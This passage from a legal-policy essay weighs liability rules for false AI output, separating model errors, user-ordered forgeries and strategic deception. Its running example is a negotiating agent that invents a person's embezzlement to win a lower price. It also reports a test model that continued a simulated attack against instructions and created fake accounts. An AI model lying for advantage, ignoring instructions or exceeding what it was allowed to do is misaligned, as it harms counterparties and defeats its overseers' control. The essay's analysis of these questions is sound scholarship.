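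English and American courts generally don't let a party use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud. A disclaimer written with hallucinations in mind shouldn't have that effect either, but the point is still open. Adams observed that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of intentional falsehood, and she left the disclaimers for later in the case. If courts let a general warning excuse deception, an operator could profit from its agent's lies and avoid liability by adding one sentence to the agent's messages.

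The remaining confusion is to treat strategic deception as user-directed fabrication, which means blaming the user for a lie that the model chose. In a hypothetical version of Doe's negotiation, a manager at the company using the service might have typed "get the best price you can". The operator might argue that the manager had ordered the lie by typing this. If a court agreed, the company would pay for a message it had neither chosen nor seen, and whoever trained the agent to value a low price above the truth would have no reason to train it differently.

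Careful customers would then add "do not lie" to their instructions. That might not be enough, since Mythos 5 sometimes continued its simulated attack despite a written instruction not to.

### Databases and benchmarks that mix the kinds

Researchers and legislators often learn about false output from incident databases, whose entries can get basic facts wrong. The OECD incident monitor's entry on Starbuck's case, *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026), attributes accusations of sexual assault against him to Bard, but his complaint attributes them to Gemma and Gemini. The entry's summary also presents the falsehoods as established, although the explanation beneath it calls them alleged.

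The OECD marks the summary as AI-generated, so this minor error may be a hallucination. The software may instead have copied a journalist's mistake, since Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also describes the lawsuit as being about Bard. Readers can't tell from the published text which happened.

Counting such entries would create a more serious problem. Starbuck's case would count as one incident of false AI output, whether the cause was a guess, a provocative prompt or an instruction from Google. People could then cite a rising total in support of a law against deceptive AI, even if most of the increase came from users making forgeries. A database could list the cause as disputed until a court or an investigation settles it.

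Benchmarks can mislead when they count lies a model was told to tell together with lies it chose to tell, as *The MASK Benchmark* does. A developer could improve its model's score by making the model refuse to play a character or keep a secret, but the model might remain just as willing to lie for an advantage. Customers comparing scores could then choose the wrong model for a negotiation.

### Does the cause matter to the person harmed?

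Richard Stevens, a lawyer and Discovery Institute fellow who wrote the Mind Matters article, thinks Google's questions about prompts are a distraction. He argues that AI systems will make false statements about people and that the victims may never learn where, when or to whom. The damage to a victim's reputation is the same whether the statement came from a model's error, a user's leading question or deliberate deception by the model.

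This approach has much in its favor. Every distinction gives the defendant another point to contest, and the defendant usually holds the evidence. If Doe's firm had to spend $200,000 to obtain the logs and have an expert replay the negotiation, suing over a $50,000 loss would make no sense. The Munich publishers got an order against Google less than four months after their first complaint, without anyone establishing why the model had connected them with a scam. Starbuck waited nine months for a ruling that only allowed his case to continue. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because he is asking for damages as well as an injunction, but the German court did save time by not investigating the cause.

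Stevens's argument is weaker when a court has to decide who should pay. If the cause of the fake news report about Doe made no difference, she would naturally sue the chatbot company, which is richer and easier to find than her former colleague. He could then do the same thing to someone else at the company's expense.

The cause may also matter to the victim herself, because a chatbot that confuses witnesses with defendants may repeat the accusation long after her former colleague has stopped.

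## Which rules would keep them apart?

Some proposals for AI liability would let a victim like Jane Doe win without proving why the model produced the falsehood. The simplest is the duty of notice and blocking that Eugene Volokh suggested in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). Once someone tells an AI company that its model is producing a particular libel, the company would have to take reasonable steps to block it. If it did nothing, a court could find that it knew the statement was false. Volokh had earlier compared a publisher who leaves a known falsehood online to an owner who leaves defamatory graffiti on a wall, as Dickinson explains in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026).

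The duty works well for a model error that recurs, such as the confusion of Doe with the defendant. It helps much less with a forgery, because the former colleague already has his fake report and doesn't need the chatbot again. In the negotiation, Doe's partner has already accepted the lower price by the time anyone complains, and blocking the sentence about embezzlement wouldn't stop the agent from telling the next firm that its director is bankrupt.

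A real embezzler could send the company the same letter that Doe sent, and a company that can't easily check the claim will be tempted to block every statement that draws a complaint. The complaint should therefore identify the statement and include some evidence that it is false.

Volokh has also set out the case against liability in *The First Stab Theory*, a post on his law blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. It gives perhaps the strongest argument for immunity, that AI output can be a valuable first attempt at the user's own research. This assumes the user will go on to check the output. The argument has some force for the recruiter's summary but none for the negotiation, because Doe's partner was not researching anything.

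### Standards that ignore the reason for a falsehood

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard that would apply before anyone complains. Under it, AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. An evaluator would consider what information the system had access to, how well current AI understands the subject, and how much certainty the context requires, but not why the system made the statement.

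They preferred this to a rule that only forbids a model from contradicting its own beliefs, partly because a developer could get around that rule and profit by training the model to believe convenient falsehoods. They call this "strategic delusion".

Both the botched summary and the negotiator's message would probably fail this test, since the correct facts were available each time. Whether the agent had opened the background check would not matter, because access is enough. For the forged news report, Evans and colleagues would let responsibility fall on the person who gave the instruction. They also accept that some systems need not be truthful, and any workable version of the test would need an exception for fiction.

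The weakness is that a slip and a lie would receive the same penalty if they were equally false and equally easy to recognise. The lie is worse because the agent will repeat it whenever the price is negotiable. Evans and colleagues allow that later standards might consider whether an untruth was motivated or random, which would bring back the question they set aside. They also worry that political interests could gain control of whoever judges the truth. That danger is small for a claim about a criminal record but much larger for one about the effects of minimum wages.

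*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) addresses subtler faults. It uses the term "careless speech" for confident answers that contain small inaccuracies, oversimplifications or bias, and that gradually damage public knowledge. It proposes that developers have a legal duty to minimise careless speech by drawing on diverse sources, reporting publicly on how they do so and involving the public.

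Wachter and colleagues find the most promising legal basis in a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Google's autocomplete had added "fraud" and "Scientology" to a businessman's name. The court held that Google had to prevent violations of personality rights once it knew about them, but did not have to filter suggestions in advance. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that this falls short of a duty to be accurate from the start.

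The duty they propose could reduce the number of errors, including errors too small for anyone to sue over. It would do little about user-directed fabrication or strategic deception, because better sources don't stop a forger and the negotiating agent already had an accurate source. The paper describes language models as "incidental truth tellers", which are right by probability and not by intent. That description is fair for a model that guesses birthdays but poor for an agent that lies only when money is at stake.

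A general duty of this kind would also face constitutional objections in the United States. *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (Volokh, 2024) argues that the First Amendment probably protects AI output, subject to established exceptions such as defamation. *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (James Madison Institute, 2025) also treats a developer's choice of training data and safeguards as expression. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours, so speech does not lose protection just because it is false. Notice and blocking is constitutionally safer because it stays within defamation law.

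### Do courts need new rules at all?

Dickinson thinks existing law is mostly sufficient. Defamation depends on fault and publication, so it makes no difference whether the mistake came from a person or from a badly designed machine. He cites a 1983 Georgia libel case over a telephone directory that printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". He also warns that laws written for one technology become outdated. In 1901 Minnesota required licensed lift operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

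This account is reasonable for model errors and ordered fabrications. It is least convincing for strategic deception, because Dickinson relies there on fraud and consumer protection law. His examples are tricks that a person designed, such as fake countdown timers on shopping sites, whereas nobody designed the lie in Doe's negotiation.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also wants to build on negligence but thinks courts must extend it. He gives an example close to Doe's, in which a careless developer releases a sales agent that defrauds a consumer. The consumer would usually recover nothing under ordinary negligence law, which rarely covers purely financial loss. He calls this a "remedial black hole". He proposes a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if the agents were legal persons.

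Under that duty, Doe's firm could sue the developer for the $50,000 without showing that any human meant to lie, but it would still have to prove carelessness. A court would also have to decide whether the message would have been fraud if a person had sent it, so whether the firm has a claim could depend on whether the message was an error or a deception.

Ramakrishnan's other change would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's clearly flawed behaviour alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Dickinson points to an older doctrine with a similar effect, *res ipsa loquitur*, which applies to accidents that ordinarily happen only through negligence. The inference would help Doe with the botched summary, because anyone who reads the judgment can see that the model confused two people. It should not apply to the forged report, since a chatbot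 that writes what a user orders has not malfunctioned in the same sense.

### Strict liability and punitive damages

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, addresses a different problem, which is that the worst AI disasters would cause more harm than any company could pay for. The prospect of a lawsuit therefore deters too little. He would make developers strictly liable and add punitive damages in smaller cases, so that a company pays for the risk of a disaster before one happens.

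He designed this for catastrophes, not libel, but strict liability would cover both model errors and strategic deception. The punitive part makes more sense for deception than for an error such as a wrong birthday, because an agent that lies to win a small contract may be showing a tendency that is dangerous elsewhere.

Even for deception, though, a court can award damages only if there is an injured claimant. Claude Mythos 5's fake accounts in the AISI test caused no known harm, so they would probably not have led to an award. Weil concedes that his scheme deters large incidents only if smaller, more likely ones accompany them. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepts that companies might eliminate the warning signs without doing much to reduce the danger. He would therefore make the award depend heavily on how closely the small harm is linked to the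 large risk. This problem is acute for deception, because the cheapest way to avoid lawsuits may be to build a model whose lies are harder to detect.

Strict liability is least suited to user-directed fabrication. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner uses the lessons to steal from a crypto wallet. Making the developer pay for the theft would discourage it from offering lessons to anyone, because a company bears all the costs under strict liability but receives only part of the benefit its model brings to the public.

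Weil responds that governments should subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to block any particular risky answer, and that a subsidy for each useful answer would be very hard to run. He seems right, since it is hard to see how an agency could pay a chatbot company for each piece of satire its users write.

### An example with invented numbers

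Suppose a chatbot's errors about real people cause $500,000 of harm a year. A filter that checks such claims would cost $200,000 and cut the harm to $100,000. It would prevent $400,000 of harm, twice what it costs, so a careful developer should buy it. If the filter cut the harm only to $350,000, it would prevent $150,000 of harm, less than it costs, and the developer could reasonably refuse.

Forgeries ordered by users cause another $500,000 in harm. The same filter reduces this only to $400,000, because forgers reword their requests. It also blocks lawful fiction worth $400,000 to the people who want it.

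| Where the developer uses the filter | Cost of filter | Lawful fiction lost | Harm prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers only | $200,000 | $0 | $400,000 | +$200,000 |
| Requests to invent only | $200,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | −$500,000 |
| Everything | $200,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 | −$100,000 |

A filter that can't tell a factual question from a request for fiction isn't worth buying for a system that handles both, although it would be well worth it for one that only gives factual answers.

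Making users liable may reduce forgery more cheaply than the filter. If tracing and suing forgers costs $50,000 a year and deters enough others to cut the harm from $500,000 to $300,000, it prevents $200,000 of harm. But if most forgers are anonymous and the harm falls only to $480,000, the lawsuits cost more than the harm they prevent. The filter also looks better for some content, such as fake intimate images. There it might block only $20,000 worth of lawful material and cut the harm to $100,000, so it would cost $220,000 in total and prevent $400,000 of harm.

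For strategic deception, suppose each lie costs someone $50,000 but victims discover only one in ten. A company that pays for the lies people discover can expect each lie to cost it:

0.1 × $50,000 = $5,000

It has no financial reason to spend $20,000 on preventing one. The standard correction in the economics of law is to divide the harm by the chance of detection:

$50,000 / 0.1 = $500,000

The company then pays an average of $50,000 per lie, the same as the harm. If better records let victims discover half the lies, the right award falls to $100,000. If courts kept awarding $500,000, the company would pay an average of $250,000 per lie and might withdraw a useful agent.

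Nothing in this formula depends on intent. An error that victims rarely discover calls for the same multiplier as a lie that they rarely discover. Deception probably needs a higher one in practice, because a lie works only while the other side believes it. But suppose courts reserved the tenfold award for deception and wrongly put one in five errors in that category. The average award for a $50,000 error would be:

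0.8 × $50,000 + 0.2 × $500,000 = $140,000

American courts could not apply the formula freely either. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation. A tenfold total would just fit within that limit, but a hundredfold total would exceed it. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. That could also be an obstacle for Weil, since most of the harm he wants companies to pay for has not happened to anyone.

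### Records, access and the burden of proof

A court can apply different rules to the three kinds only if it can tell them apart. In American federal courts, a company must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. Doe may not learn of the agent's message until routine deletion has removed the logs. The judge can then tell the jury to assume that the lost logs were unfavourable to the company only if the company meant to deprive her of them. A company that deletes everything after 30 days may therefore be better off than one that keeps evidence against itself.

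Legislators could reverse this with a duty to keep certain records and a presumption against anyone who fails to produce them, as the EU's product liability directive partly does. An operator would have to produce the prompt if it blames a user for ordering a forgery, and the log if it claims its agent never opened the background check. The former colleague who claims he asked an innocent question would have to show the whole chat.

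The presumption should have limits. A developer that releases an open-weight model never sees the prompts and can't be expected to keep them. A missing log is also weak evidence that an agent lied, so it could reasonably support ordinary compensation but not a tenfold award.

The main drawback is the loss of privacy. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, because news publishers wanted them for a copyright lawsuit. The order covered conversations that users had chosen to delete and applied to millions of people with no connection to the dispute.

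A narrower duty could require operators to keep records of what their agents send to outsiders, perhaps for two years, and let them delete private chats sooner unless someone complains. Users can save their own chats, but an outsider has no other way to learn which files the agent opened. This rule would leave Doe worse off in the case of the recruiter's summary, because she would have to depend on the recruiter's copy if the operator had deleted the chat.

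Access to the model could expose trade secrets. A judge could appoint one neutral expert to test the relevant version on the company's premises, under a confidentiality order, and to report the results without revealing how the model works. That protects the company fairly well, but it is too expensive for small claims, where Ramakrishnan's inference from an obvious malfunction would be more useful.

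He considers one drawback of presuming carelessness. Claimants who must prove it uncover information about how companies manage risks, and they have less reason to look for that information if the law presumes carelessness. He thinks it would be unfair to make an injured person bear the burden of informing the public, and notes that early claimants against OpenAI have made detailed allegations about its conduct anyway. He is more worried that liability discourages developers from investigating their own models, and concludes that AI also needs regulation in advance. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) had rejected an earlier version of the view that tort law should play only a supporting role.

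A duty to correct could go further than blocking. A newspaper doesn't know who read a false story, but a chatbot company with logs could tell the recruiter that the summary he received was wrong. This might save Doe the job, which blocking future answers would not. But the company would have to keep private chats for longer and search them for her name, and its corrections would sometimes remind people of an accusation they had forgotten.

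These duties are hardest on small companies. A large developer already has staff who handle complaints and court orders, while a firm of five people may have to stop work on its product to answer one. The law could give small operators more time to respond and let them pay an outside service to store their logs. Exempting them entirely would be a mistake, because a negotiating agent can do as much harm whether a small firm or a large one sells it.

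### One strict rule for all three

The strongest alternative is to compensate the victim before sorting the cases. The company whose system produced a damaging falsehood would pay, whatever the cause, and could then recover the money from a user who had ordered the falsehood. This has a precedent in American defamation law, which, as Dickinson notes, historically imposed strict liability, so a publisher could have to pay for an honest and careful mistake.

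Doe would gain a great deal, because she would have to prove the false statement, the harm and which system made the statement, but not anyone's state of mind or lack of care. In a second lawsuit, the company and the user, who have copies of the chat, would argue over who asked for what. Companies would have a strong reason to keep good records, since they could not recover anything without them.

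The rule works less well if users can't pay. Return to the invented numbers, and suppose the company already filters factual answers. Extending the filter to fiction costs nothing more and prevents $100,000 of harm from forgeries. The fiction it would block is worth $400,000 to users but earns the company only $40,000. If the company can recover nothing from forgers, it saves $100,000 by extending the filter and loses $40,000, so it blocks the fiction. If it can recover a share *r* of what it pays out, it will leave the fiction alone only if:

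(1 − r) × $100,000 < $40,000

That means recovering more than 60%, which seems unlikely when many forgers are anonymous or poor. The company could improve its chances by checking every user's identity and demanding a deposit, but honest users would then lose privacy and some money.

The rule would also encourage fraud. Two friends could agree that one will use an AI system to generate a libel about the other, show it to a few people and share the compensation. The company would need a defence against claimants who had arranged their own injury, and courts would again have to study prompts before deciding whether the company must pay.

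Small operators might go bankrupt. Writing in Noema, Weil points out that a company facing damages beyond its assets and insurance has no financial reason to avoid causing more harm. Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability often gives such a company worse incentives than negligence does, because being careful no longer protects it from having to pay. Compulsory insurance would help, and Weil's current framework, as Harvard College (2026) describes it, includes insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

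In the United States, *Gertz* would keep the rule out of much of defamation law. A legislature would have more freedom to apply it to financial losses like the one in Doe's negotiation.

For strategic deception, the rule would close the gap in fraud law, but compensation equal to the harm would still deter too little if victims discover only one lie in ten. To award more, a court would have to estimate how often such lies escape notice, which would again require examining logs and replaying negotiations. But strict liability threatens lawful speech less here than anywhere else, because a buyer has no legitimate need for an agent that invents convictions during a negotiation, whereas people have good reasons to want invented stories from a chatbot.
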